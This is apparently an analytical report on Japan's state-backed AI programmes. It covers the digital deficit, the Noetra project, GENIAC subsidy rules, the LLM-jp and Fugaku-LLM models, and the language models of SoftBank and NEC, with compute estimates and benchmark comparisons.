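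The deficit may have stopped growing for now. In July 2026 Kugo, an economist at the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo, attributed the pause partly to rising exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. Japan can also afford its digital imports. According to METI's *経常収支及び対内外直接投資の動向*, its current account (trade in goods and services, investment income and transfers) had a record surplus of about 32.2 trillion yen in 2025, even though the overall services deficit widened.

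That surplus supports the yen less than its size suggests. Kugo (2026), in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, calculates that Japan's surplus on foreign income, mostly from investments, grew by 207% between 2010 and 2025, but by only 50% excluding exchange-rate effects and profits that foreign subsidiaries kept abroad. Profits that stay abroad do not lead anyone to buy yen, whereas a Japanese company usually has to sell yen to pay a cloud computing bill in dollars. The digital deficit can therefore be a concern even though Japan has a large surplus.

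The deficit is still a weak argument for Noetra. NEDO says that it will grow because Japan's specialised models are built on foreign ones, but a company that adapts an open-weight model usually pays nothing for the weights. Money goes abroad when a company rents a closed model or foreign cloud services, and the company could avoid both by running an open-weight model in a Japanese data centre operator's facility. Much of the deficit also comes from spending that a new model would not reduce, such as Japanese companies' advertising on Google.

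The programme is also small compared with the deficit. A trillion yen over five years averages 200 billion yen a year. If Noetra's models replaced that much spending on foreign services each year, the saving would be about 3% of the 2024 deficit. The deficit leaves out imports of processors, which count as trade in goods. A programme that reduced payments for foreign AI services but bought many foreign chips could improve the digital balance without improving Japan's overall trade balance.

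### Who decides how much power AI uses?

Japan produces little of its own energy, so NEDO has reason to care about efficiency. A model's power use depends partly on how its developer designs it. LLM-jp's mixture-of-experts model, for example, needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as the group's dense model, a saving that users could not get by choosing a different data centre.

But foreign developers pay for electricity too, so they have the same incentive to reduce the cost of each token. LLM-jp took the design of its efficient model from Alibaba's Qwen3. Users of open-weight models can also use less electricity by picking a smaller model or storing a model's parameters with less precision, so that less data moves through the processor.

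A tokeniser suited to Japanese would also save power, because the model would process fewer tokens. But developers do not need to train a model from scratch to get one. They can extend an existing model's tokeniser, as Smith and colleagues did for Hindi and Vietnamese.

Running AI in Japan also adds to the country's own electricity use, whereas a request sent from Japan to a server in the United States uses American electricity. Noetra's planned computing centre will have a capacity of 140 megawatts, according to TNW, and would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. AI might eventually save more than that by making factories more efficient, but the savings would depend on how well it worked and how widely companies used it, regardless of who trained it.

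### Japanese language and institutions

Foreign developers choose their training data mainly for other markets, and American companies have little reason to teach a model Japanese tax rules or town office paperwork in depth. A Japanese developer can give this material more weight from the start, as LLM-jp did with Japanese text in general.

Language is still the weakest reason to train a model from scratch, because it is the easiest of the five concerns to fix later. A developer can continue pretraining a foreign model on Japanese text, and a user can include a current law or company manual with a question. Including the document is often better for institutions, because their rules change every year and even a model trained entirely in Japan would go out of date. Training from scratch mainly adds control over what the model learns first and from which sources. That control matters more to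 a government that wants to know why a model gives a certain answer than to a company that wants accurate summaries of Japanese contracts.

### The case for buying and adapting

*Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns* accepts that dependence on foreign technology companies is a problem but advises against trying to replace them in every area. It recommends targeted spending on research and active use of existing services to speed up Japan's digitalisation.

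The economic case for using foreign models is strong. Hospitals and factories benefit from AI by reorganising their work around it, and they can start today with a foreign model. If they wait for a domestic one, they lose several years of improvements. Foreign developers can spread the cost of training over customers around the world, while a Japanese company would have to recover it mostly at home. A model that cost hundreds of billions of yen may also be out of date within a year.

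Adapting a model also costs far less than training one from scratch. By the usual rule of thumb, training an existing model on another 100 billion tokens takes about a hundredth of the computing power that LLM-jp used to pretrain a model of the same size on 10.5 trillion tokens. The money saved could pay for software, sensors and engineers in companies that have barely begun to use AI. Several Japanese developers have already adapted foreign models, some with NEDO's support.

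NEDO argues that processors cost too much and demand is too uncertain for the market to supply a domestic alternative before Japan needs one. A team that started work only after losing access to foreign models would need years to catch up. Japan can build a domestic model and still spend on applications, since METI wants Japanese companies to build their own specialised models on Noetra's.

This reply justifies a modest programme better than a very large one. Japan could maintain a skilled team and train a competent model for much less than a trillion yen, while most companies kept using whichever models worked best. Spending a trillion yen makes sense only if Noetra can build something that Japanese companies could not otherwise get.

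### Why robots and not a rival chatbot

Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, wants to use data from factories, elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. He describes physical AI and robotics as "fields in which Japan can capitalize on its strengths". Asia Times writes that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general-purpose models.

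Data is the best reason for the choice. A chatbot learns mostly from text, and Japanese text is scarce, as LLM-jp found. A robot also needs records of movements, forces and mistakes. Japanese manufacturers have been producing these records for decades, and companies keep most of them private, so American laboratories cannot download them from the web.

Japan also has companies that could put the results into machines. TNW puts Japan's share of the world market for industrial robots at close to 70%. These manufacturers already have customers, service engineers and experience of making machines safe around people. They also have a motive, because Chinese competitors are moving into more advanced products. Japan's shortage of workers is another reason to automate, and NEDO lists the shortage among the problems the programme should help solve.

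Tamba's phrase "last chance" is about timing. American and Chinese companies already have popular chatbots and far more experience building them, so a Japanese rival would start well behind. According to TNW, Tamba is betting that the contest in robotics is still open.

The bet could fail even if the reasoning about Japan's strengths is right. A large share of robot sales does not give a country good software, and a factory robot that repeats one precise movement may produce little data useful to a machine in a care home. The useful records are spread across many companies in different formats, and someone has to collect and label them. Foreign developers can also make agreements with manufacturers, so Japan's data advantage will last only if its companies share more with Noetra than with anyone else.

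Noetra still has to compete in language models despite choosing robots. A robot needs general knowledge and reasoning to follow a spoken request and plan a task, which is why NEDO put those abilities first. Noetra's first product will therefore be a language model, and Japanese companies will be able to compare it directly with foreign models that are free to download.

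## What have earlier government programmes produced?

The Japanese state had been funding language models for more than two years when METI chose Noetra. METI and NEDO run GENIAC, which mainly supports companies. The education ministry funds work on the LLM-jp models at the National Institute of Informatics (NII). A group of universities and companies trained Fugaku-LLM on the state-funded supercomputer Fugaku. These programmes spread modest sums over many models, whereas FRONTia puts most of its money into one.

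### How GENIAC pays for a model

A developer proposes a model, and the state pays part of the cost of building it, mostly for processors. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) sets out the terms for the fourth and latest cycle. Companies and universities with a research base in Japan can apply, alone or together. A foreign organisation can join if the project needs its expertise, its facilities or its help in winning an international standard.

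NEDO pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two thirds of a smaller company's. Large companies can claim only for computing and data preparation, while smaller ones can also claim for other outsourced work, supplies and some travel. NEDO covers all eligible costs of a developer's joint research with a university or public institute.

In the first cycle, NII planned to use computing power that the programme supplied. Fourth-cycle developers have to find their own supplier, and METI does not let them buy from academic or public research institutions. The subsidy therefore also brings business to commercial data centres.

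METI and NEDO assess the bids. They look for a demanding numerical target, a realistic estimate of the computing needed and a team that has run large numbers of processors before. A developer gets extra points for testing the model with a user company during the project, and more for doing so with a company abroad. Projects normally last six months. A developer can ask for up to a year, but only if it trains its model from scratch and runs a trial with users.

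The developer owns the results. It has to share what it learned, for example in blog posts or talks, but it can keep its weights, code and data private. For Noetra, by contrast, NEDO will hold the rights to the main model and wants users to get the weights.

| Cycle | Development period | Examples of what developers set out to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | February to August 2024 | General Japanese language models of 10 billion to 175 billion parameters, a speech model, a driving model |
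| Second | October 2024 to April 2025 | Models for pharmacy, anime, food retail, climate planning and customer support |
| Third | August 2025 to March 2026 | Models for factory controllers, satellite images, surgery and building design |
| Fourth | About July 2026 to January 2027, longer for some projects | Models for car repair, financial documents, taxis, drone inspections and online shopping |

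NEDO budgeted about 10 billion yen for the fourth cycle and set no limit for a single project. In June 2026, METI announced 16 winning projects in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), so the budget averages about 625 million yen per project. With the developers' own share, the average project would cost between 0.9 and 1.25 billion yen. The same announcement gives dates for the first three cycles but no costs.

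### The move to specialised models

NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* gives an overview of project plans, including ten from the first cycle. About half were for general language models that worked well in Japanese, including the NII and University of Tokyo projects and a 100-billion-parameter model from a subsidiary of Preferred Networks. Stockmark, a Tokyo company that sells business information services, wanted a model that rarely invented facts. It aimed for 90% correct answers on a set of business questions on which ChatGPT had scored 40%.

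Most of the second-cycle projects in the overview focused on one industry or one kind of data. Stockmark now planned a model that could read the diagrams in design documents and proposals. EQUES, a start-up, planned a model with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters for pharmaceutical companies, and hoped it would come close to GPT-4 on tasks modelled on the companies' daily work. For the third cycle, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧* lists proposals for a model to write "ladder programs", the code that runs factory controllers, and another to support surgeons.

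METI's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026), a July presentation, lists only one of the 16 fourth-cycle projects under "language". That project, from Sakana AI, starts from existing open models. Another winner, Direava, wants to predict bleeding or organ damage a few seconds ahead from surgical video. The online marketplace Mercari is training a search model on records of more than 4 billion items.

METI explains this emphasis by saying that developers may be running out of text on the internet and that further progress will depend on data from workplaces, which it estimates at 60% of all data in circulation. The ministry now sees the general model as FRONTia's responsibility and models for particular fields as GENIAC's. But developers had begun to specialise in late 2024, well before FRONTia existed, probably in part because the grants were small. A developer with six months and about a billion yen has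 little chance of matching the best general models, but it might build the best available model for a narrower task, such as reading Japanese invoices.

### The University of Tokyo's contest

The University of Tokyo used its first-cycle project to train people as well as to build a model. It originally planned to have eight teams of company staff, researchers and students, about 100 people in all. Each team would build a model of about 10 billion parameters and test its own ideas, such as a different ratio of depth to width or a better tokeniser. The best team, with a few additions, would then build a 50-billion-parameter model using what all eight had learned.

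The contest drew more people than planned. The Matsuo-Iwasawa laboratory had taught a course on large language models to 700 people, and organised about 200 of them into seven teams. The winning team built an "8×8B" model, a mixture of experts with eight sets of expert blocks based on an 8-billion-parameter design. The experts share the rest of the network, so the model has fewer than 64 billion parameters in total. The whole project ran from April to August 2024.

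The 8×8B model scored 76 on JGLUE, a set of Japanese comprehension tests, and beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the university's summary of results. This was a good result for a team formed only that spring, but the comparison makes the model look better than it was, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old and OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024. JGLUE also consists mostly of short questions with fixed answers, so it is a poor measure of how well a model writes or holds a conversation. The university reported that the 8×8B model matched existing models on newer tests of those skills, but its summary gives no scores for them.

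The university published all eight models, along with the code, the training data and an account of how it developed them. This makes the project unusually useful to the next team, regardless of how the model ranks.

### Fugaku-LLM, a model trained without GPUs

In 2023, Fujitsu, the state research institute RIKEN, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Tohoku University started a project to train a language model on Fugaku, a supercomputer that RIKEN operates in Kobe. Nagoya University and the companies CyberAgent and Kotoba Technologies joined later. Nearly all developers train language models on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, but GPUs were scarce in 2023. Fugaku has no GPUs and uses general-purpose processors that Fujitsu designed mainly for scientific simulations.

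The usual training software was designed for GPUs, so the partners had to adapt it for Fugaku. They reported making matrix multiplication, the main calculation, six times faster and communication between processors three times faster.

The partners behind Fugaku-LLM released it in May 2024. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 380 billion tokens, some 60% of them Japanese. The training used 13,824 of Fugaku's single-processor nodes, less than a tenth of the machine. The model averaged 5.5 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades conversations. By the partners' account, this was the best score of any open model that a Japanese developer had trained on its own data. They published the weights and code and allowed commercial use.

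Japan showed with Fugaku-LLM that it could train a model without American GPUs, at a size that was respectable in Japan at the time, but Fugaku was not an attractive alternative to GPUs. The training run took about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb. An Nvidia H100 GPU can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run project, so 512 of them could have done the same work in under two days. NII used GPUs for its larger models.

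### The LLM-jp series

LLM-jp released its first model, with 13 billion parameters, in October 2023. For GENIAC's first cycle, NII proposed a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. NII planned to pretrain it on 1.35 trillion tokens, about half of them Japanese, and then train it on about 200,000 example instructions.

The model ended up with 172 billion parameters and considerably more training. NII released a preview in September 2024, a month after the GENIAC cycle ended, and the finished model, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, in December. It trained the model on Nvidia H100 GPUs in commercial clouds. On Japanese tests, NII reported better results than GPT-3.5, again a model that OpenAI had long since improved on.

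The model's openness was more distinctive than its scores. NII described it as the world's largest fully open model because NII published the training data as well as the weights. Meta and Alibaba release the weights of Llama and Qwen but not the training text. Researchers can check whether LLM-jp's model was trained on a particular test question or copyrighted book.

In the next series, LLM-jp-3.1, NII made smaller models much better at following instructions by adding a stage of continued pretraining and improving the post-training. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4* reports that the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 6.30 on the Japanese MT-Bench, up from 4.64 for its predecessor, and slightly beat an earlier 13-billion-parameter model. The flagship, now a mixture of experts with 73 billion parameters (22 billion active), beat a 2023 version of GPT-4.

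#### LLM-jp-4

NII released the first LLM-jp-4 models, with 8.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, in April 2026. It trained them on ABCI 3.0, the AI supercomputer run by AIST, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. For supervised fine-tuning, the developers turned about 1.3 million instructions into 5.4 billion tokens of examples, then used about 150,000 more examples for preference training, according to NII's project summary for ABCI. A dense model with 33 billion parameters followed later in 2026.

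Both April models beat GPT-4o on MT-Bench in Japanese and English, according to the announcement. LLM-jp has since published a fuller set of scores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. The LLM-jp-4 scores below are for the medium reasoning setting, which allows longer reasoning than the low setting.

| Model | Japanese MT-Bench | LLM-jp's own Japanese instructions | Safety in Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
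| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 7.82 | 3.61 | 3.70 |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 8.00 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 7.29 | 4.07 | 4.00 |

GPT-4o comes last on MT-Bench but first on the other two tests, so the claim that LLM-jp-4 is "better than GPT-4o" holds only for MT-Bench. The instruction test, which consists of 400 single questions written by people, may be closer to everyday use. GPT-4o was also almost two years old when NII made the comparison and, unlike LLM-jp-4, does not reason before it answers. These scores cannot be compared with those of the LLM-jp-3 series, because GPT-4o judged the earlier models and GPT-5.4, which judged these, grades more strictly.

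NII also built LLM-jp-4-VL 9B, a model that reads images, on top of the 8-billion-parameter model. NII trained it on 33.4 million examples in Japanese and English, or about 180 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what Alibaba used at the same stage for Qwen3-VL. A test version matched the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B on average across Japanese tasks and did particularly well on questions about Japanese culture and common knowledge. This is encouraging for Noetra's omnimodal model, though that model must also handle video, sound and physical space.

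#### Why the newer models are smaller

NII used about as much computing power to train the 33-billion-parameter model as it did to train the earlier 172-billion-parameter model. The estimates below use the same rule as before and include LLM-jp-4's mid-training.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fugaku-LLM | May 2024 | 13 billion | 0.38 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² |
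| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | April 2026 | 3.8 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | April 2026 | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 2026 | 33.2 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. NII trained its 172-billion-parameter model on about 12 tokens per parameter and its 33-billion-parameter model on about 350. It could train the smaller model this way in 2026 because it had much more text by then, though most of the added text was English.

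A smaller model is also cheaper to use. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 172-billion-parameter model take up 344 gigabytes and need at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights of the 33-billion-parameter model take up 66 gigabytes and just fit on one. This difference can determine whether a university laboratory or a mid-sized company uses the model.

The mixture of experts went further in this direction, scoring only 0.18 points lower than the 33-billion-parameter model on Japanese MT-Bench with less than an eighth of the computing. NII is also developing a larger mixture of experts, with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active, and plans to release it by March 2027. Training that model on the same 11.7 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly as many as the 172-billion-parameter model of 2024 took.

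#### What LLM-jp-4.1 changed

NII released LLM-jp-4.1 on 28 September 2026, in the same three sizes as LLM-jp-4. According to NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), the developers changed only the post-training, greatly expanding and improving the training examples, with more on mathematics, science and engineering. In NII's tests, the new models did better than LLM-jp-4 models of the same size in mathematics, science and following instructions. The announcement does not include the size of these gains.

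The new models can also call tools, which means they can write a request to another program, such as a calculator or a database search, and use the result in their answers. AI agents depend on this ability, and Noetra's first model is supposed to support agents. LLM-jp-4 lacked it in April 2026, more than a year after commercial developers had made agents a main use of their models.

LLM-jp-4 also tended to add information nobody had asked for. NII changed the examples so that the new models answer briefly but still give full explanations in subjects such as mathematics.

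NII will introduce reinforcement learning only in its next series, LLM-jp-4.2. It has the data and skills to train a sound base model, but it is late to reinforcement learning, where leading developers have recently made much of their progress. Noetra will have to train a base model and apply reinforcement learning within its first year.

### How the programmes compare in money and computing power

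GENIAC's fourth cycle has a budget of about 10 billion yen. METI had separately approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies to expand the supply of AI computing, according to OECD's *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). The state committed about seven times as much to those data centres as to the latest round of model developers, though developers benefit if more processors are available in Japan. FRONTia's budget for fiscal 2026 alone is nearly 40 times that of GENIAC's fourth cycle.

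The largest training run in the table used more than 70 times as much computing as Fugaku-LLM. But the computing used to train public research models has barely grown since December 2024. NII's biggest run in 2026 used only about 8% more than the one it finished that month. The 2026 run would have taken around 1.6 million hours on a single H100, or a little over four months on 512 of them.

That is too large for a typical GENIAC project, which has six months for everything, including data preparation, failed attempts and testing. The 172-billion-parameter model took almost as much computing and was not finished within its cycle. A GENIAC developer that wants to finish on time has good reason to choose a smaller model, a narrower task or weights someone else has trained. Noetra has far more money and almost five years, so it does not face the same limits.

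### What the programmes left behind

The University of Tokyo gave about 200 people practice in building a model, and LLM-jp had more than 2,600 participants by March 2026. The number of experienced engineers is smaller, because only one of the university's seven teams trained the larger model, and many LLM-jp participants attend meetings or share data without ever running a large training job. The most direct link between the earlier programmes and Noetra is Preferred Networks, which trained models with GENIAC's support and now lends Noetra some of the engineers who trained them.

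GENIAC is running another contest for beginners. In 2026 it is offering students computing resources and other support worth about 400 million yen, plus about 30 million yen in prizes, to build open foundation models related to physical AI. METI wants to reach students who could not otherwise get enough processors.

LLM-jp has left the most for other developers to build on. Its release page has the weights, the post-training examples, the software for testing models and most of the pretraining text (licensing restrictions kept LLM-jp from releasing the rest). At least one company, Third-intelligence, has already built on the models in its research. It gave LLM-jp-4's mixture-of-experts model further training in reasoning and released the result as *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*. Noetra could start from the same pretraining text, which would save it months of collecting and cleaning web pages.

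Companies in GENIAC have released less publicly, because the programme lets them keep their models and data. Its newer data projects may matter more to Noetra. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc, all investors in Noetra, are together recording about 5,000 hours of touch, vision and movement data from delicate factory work. Another project aims to collect 100 terabytes of data from the production equipment of about 100 companies, and a third will put robots in 35 homes to record about 7,000 hours of their movements.

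FRONTia plans to work with GENIAC on data about friction and touch. GENIAC reported that 22 companies from its data projects met researchers from Noetra and AIST at the July workshop. The data sets are still being built, and the companies building them would own them under GENIAC's usual subsidy rules. Noetra may therefore have to negotiate for data that the state has helped pay for.

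## Which language models did SoftBank, NEC and NTT build?

SoftBank, NEC and NTT were all working on language models by 2023, and all three say they trained their models from scratch. Unlike a typical GENIAC developer, each could also sell a model to thousands of existing business customers. SoftBank built one of the largest models in Japan, NTT built one that fits on a single GPU, and NEC has marketed its models mainly for their speed.

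| | SoftBank | NEC | NTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series | Sarashina | cotomi | tsuzumi |
| First models | 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, June 2024 | 13 billion, 2023 | 7 billion, announced November 2023 |
| Largest known size | About 465 billion (mixture of experts) | 13 billion; later sizes apparently unpublished | 28.6 billion |
| Access | Online service and SoftBank's cloud; some weights open, the largest model's for non-commercial use only | Commercial service, closed weights | Through NTT group companies, often on the customer's own machines |
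| Latest version | Sarashina3, 2026 | cotomi v3, July 2025 | tsuzumi 2, October 2025, updated May 2026 |

### SoftBank starts with size

SoftBank set up a preparatory company in March 2023 and renamed it SB Intuitions that August. According to SoftBank (2023), the company's purpose was to develop models specialised for Japanese and sell services that use them. Hironobu Tamba, who now runs Noetra, was its president.

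In SoftBank's 2024 interview *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, Tamba promised a multimodal model with about 390 billion parameters by March 2025 and hoped to reach about 1 trillion later. While other Japanese companies were hurrying to launch small models, Tamba wanted to build a large one first, even if it took longer, so that SB Intuitions could derive small ones from it for many purposes. A small model trained on its own is often good at only one subject, while one derived from a large model might answer questions about Japanese law and also hold an everyday conversation.

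SB Intuitions could get Japanese text and specialists in processing it from Yahoo! JAPAN, a search service in the same group. Tamba said the text contained no personal information, the rights to it were settled, and a newcomer would need several years to collect as much.

SoftBank also bought processors, partly with state money. Its first system started running in autumn 2023 on Nvidia A100 GPUs and was rated at 0.7 exaFLOPS, or 0.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nvidia rates one A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, so the system had roughly 2,200 of them. SoftBank paid about 13 billion yen and METI about 5 billion. In May 2024 SoftBank announced another 25 exaFLOPS of newer H100 and B200 GPUs, for which it would pay about 110 billion yen and METI up to 40 billion. The state would cover up to 45 billion yen across both systems, a little over a quarter of the total and more than four times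 the budget of GENIAC's latest cycle.

This was a lot of computing power by Japanese standards. The A100 system alone, running at 40% of its rated speed, could have trained NII's 172-billion-parameter model in about three months. SoftBank announced a further system in July 2025, this one with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to the *SB Intuitions* entry in LabIndex, an online index of AI laboratories.

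### From 70 billion parameters to 465 billion

In June 2024 SB Intuitions (2024) announced the Sarashina1 models, with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters, and an improved series, Sarashina2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion. *Sarashina1-65B*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Sarashina2 beat other models, including foreign models with continued pretraining in Japanese, on five Japanese datasets. This gave some support to Tamba's argument that such adapted models keep the structure of English and sound translated. But the tests were SB Intuitions' own, and dataset scores do not measure how natural a sentence sounds.

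The largest model, Sarashina2-8x70B, followed on 8 November 2024. SB Intuitions built it from the 70-billion-parameter model by "upcycling", which turns a trained dense model into a mixture of experts. In each layer, engineers copy the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, to make eight experts. They then add a small router that chooses experts for each token, and continue training. The experts start out identical and diverge as they train on different tokens.

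The name suggests 8 × 70 = 560 billion parameters, but the experts share the rest of the network. SB Intuitions (2024) rounded the total to 400 billion and SoftBank later gave 460 billion, while PromptLayer's *sarashina2-8x70b*, a third-party description of the model, lists 465 billion. These figures almost certainly refer to the same model. They also allow an estimate of how much the experts share. If *s* is the shared part and *f* is one set of feed-forward networks, both in billions of parameters, then:

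s + f = 70 and s + 8f = 465, so f ≈ 56 and s ≈ 14

If the router picks two experts per token, a common choice, about 126 billion parameters are active at a time.

With upcycling, SB Intuitions did not have to pretrain a model of this size from the beginning. Sarashina2-8x70B still counts as trained from scratch in Japan because the company built it from its own 70-billion-parameter model. SB Intuitions reported that Sarashina2-8x70B had the best results in several of its Japanese tests, but did not name any rival model in the announcement. PromptLayer describes the training text as Japanese and English web pages.

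The model was larger than the promised 390 billion parameters and arrived well before the deadline, but it was a language model, not the multimodal model Tamba had described. SB Intuitions had not trained it to follow instructions and allowed only non-commercial use, so it was not a product. It is also expensive to run, because its weights fill 930 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and need at least 12 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

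### How the large model trains a smaller one

SoftBank sells a 70-billion-parameter model, Sarashina mini, which it improved using its large model. In SoftBank's 2025 *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, Tamba calls Sarashina mini the "student" and the large model the "teacher". The technique is distillation, which SoftBank defines as using a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Engineers typically give the large model many requests, discard its bad answers and train the small model on the rest.

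Another kind of distillation uses the large model's probabilities as well as its words. After "The capital of Japan is", for example, the large model might give "Tokyo" a probability of 97% and "Kyoto" 1%. An ordinary training example shows only that the next word was "Tokyo". A small model trained on the probabilities also learns that "Kyoto" is a more plausible mistake than "banana". This is easiest for a developer that owns both models and uses the same tokeniser for each. SoftBank's definition of distillation mentions only generated data.

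Distillation usually requires a large model that can already answer questions well. The released version of Sarashina2-8x70B could not do this reliably, so SB Intuitions must have trained it further or guided it with examples. The company had built Sarashina2-8x70B from a 70-billion-parameter model. Sarashina mini is the same size as that earlier model, so any improvement over it must have come from better training.

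Tamba's strategic reason for owning the large model was that if SB Intuitions relied on a foreign one to train its products, a change in licence or regulation could suddenly take away its freedom to develop them. Many developers restrict training on their models' outputs, but LLM-jp found suitable foreign models with open-source licences. SoftBank's large model mainly protects it in case no good new models are released under such licences.

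About 20,000 SoftBank employees began testing Sarashina mini in June 2025. Many of them regularly used ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, and Tamba admitted that "the initial internal feedback was tough". SB Intuitions then updated the model almost every week and began selling access on 28 November. SoftBank (2025) described two functions, one that writes text and one that turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings.

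### What happened to the trillion-parameter plan

In 2025, Tamba still wanted a trillion-parameter model and explained how SB Intuitions might build one. The company would train several 70-billion-parameter models in different fields, combine them, and continue training the combined model. If the models shared as much of the network as the experts in Sarashina2-8x70B do, the company would need 17 or 18 of them to reach a trillion parameters. Unlike in SB Intuitions' earlier method, the experts would already have different knowledge when the engineers combined them.

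SB Intuitions does not appear to have released such a model by early December 2026. Yoshihisa Ijiri, its head of research since 2023, replaced Tamba as president on 20 February 2026, according to SB Intuitions' *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026). Less than two months later, the press reported that the company now called Noetra would build a trillion-parameter model. SoftBank may have moved its most expensive plan to Noetra, which has state funding, but it has not said so.

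SB Intuitions has meanwhile concentrated on smaller and more specialised models. It also publishes some very small ones, such as SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-3B*, with about 3 billion parameters. In July 2026 SB Intuitions (2026) described the Sarashina3 series as its latest release and said it was expanding into models for manufacturing, medicine, finance and advertising. On 13 October it opened a free trial of six Sarashina3 models:

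- mini, for writing and conversation
- nano, for large numbers of simple tasks
- embedding, for finding documents
- rerank, for putting search results in a better order
- guard, for detecting unsafe requests
- translate, for Japanese and English

SB Intuitions claims that its tokeniser needs half as many tokens as American models do for the same Japanese text, according to Hayashi (2026), in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*. If that held for the essay passage that took 767 tokens in Japanese with OpenAI's newer tokeniser, Sarashina3 would need about 384, fewer than the 432 for the English original. Using fewer tokens would make answers faster and cheaper, but not necessarily better.

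Anyone with a Google account can join the trial, but SB Intuitions may use trial users' data to improve its models, so the trial is a poor choice for confidential documents. SoftBank sells Sarashina for such documents on a cloud service under Japanese control. クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026) reports that SoftBank announced the service on 30 June, starting with a data centre in eastern Japan, and planned to add one in western Japan in October.

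Sarashina is only part of what SoftBank sells. Under what Tamba calls a "multi-LLM strategy", SoftBank recommends good foreign models for general work and Sarashina for work that is confidential or requires knowledge of Japanese law and business customs.

### NEC sells speed

NEC announced its first language model in 2023 and advertised it as light, with "just 13 billion" parameters, and very good at Japanese. The company wanted to sell it as part of larger systems. NEC told investors that year that it planned to first work out how to use the model in an industry, then sell the result to dozens, hundreds or thousands of companies in that industry. Later it would open the model to other software and cloud companies.

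In April 2024 NEC (2024) introduced two models, cotomi Pro and cotomi Light, with new training data and a new design. It claimed they matched the quality of "global models" at more than ten times the speed. The directory LLM Reference names those global models, putting Pro level with GPT-4 and Claude, and Light level with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

LLM Reference also describes Pro as about 87% faster on two GPUs. This could mean that Pro took 87% less time to answer, which would make it nearly eight times as fast, or that it produced 87% more text per second, which would make it less than twice as fast. The first reading is more likely because it is close to NEC's own headline claim.

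NEC does not appear to have published the size of Pro, Light or any later version, but the two GPUs give a rough upper limit for Pro. If each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory and NEC stored the weights at the usual two bytes per parameter, Pro could have had at most 80 billion parameters. It probably had fewer, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

Speed is particularly valuable for agents, because an agent may call a model 20 times for one job, with each call depending on the last. At eight seconds a call, the user waits 160 seconds. A model eight times as fast cuts the wait to 20 seconds.

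NEC's speed advantage soon shrank. In late 2024, NEC (2024) described cotomi v2 as about twice as fast as "the most representative commercial" model, which it did not name. OpenAI had released the much faster GPT-4o in the meantime, so NEC may have been comparing cotomi with a faster rival than before. Speed is hard to maintain as a selling point because foreign developers also want faster models.

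NEC measured the quality of cotomi v2 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench. NEC's *cotomi強化* (2024), a presentation slide, ranks 23 entries:

| Position | Model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4o |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4 | Qwen2.5 72B |
| 7 | EZO Qwen2.5 32B, a Japanese adaptation of Alibaba's model |
| 9 | cotomi Pro v2 |
| 10 | Qwen2.5 32B |
| 12 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 14 | cotomi Fast v2 |
| 17 | GPT-4 |

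NEC's Pro v2 beat Meta's largest model in Japanese, and even the faster version beat GPT-4. But the Japanese company AXCXEPT scored higher than Pro v2 by adapting a foreign model with 32 billion parameters, which presumably cost a small fraction of what training from scratch would. The chart therefore weakens the argument that adapted models are necessarily worse at Japanese, at least for the conversations in MT-Bench.

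cotomi v3 followed in July 2025 and still appears to be the latest version. NEC wrote in its technical journal that it had designed v3 for agents and given all its employees access. According to LLM Reference, the cotomi models can take in 128,000 tokens at once and support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The directory lists no public price for cotomi.

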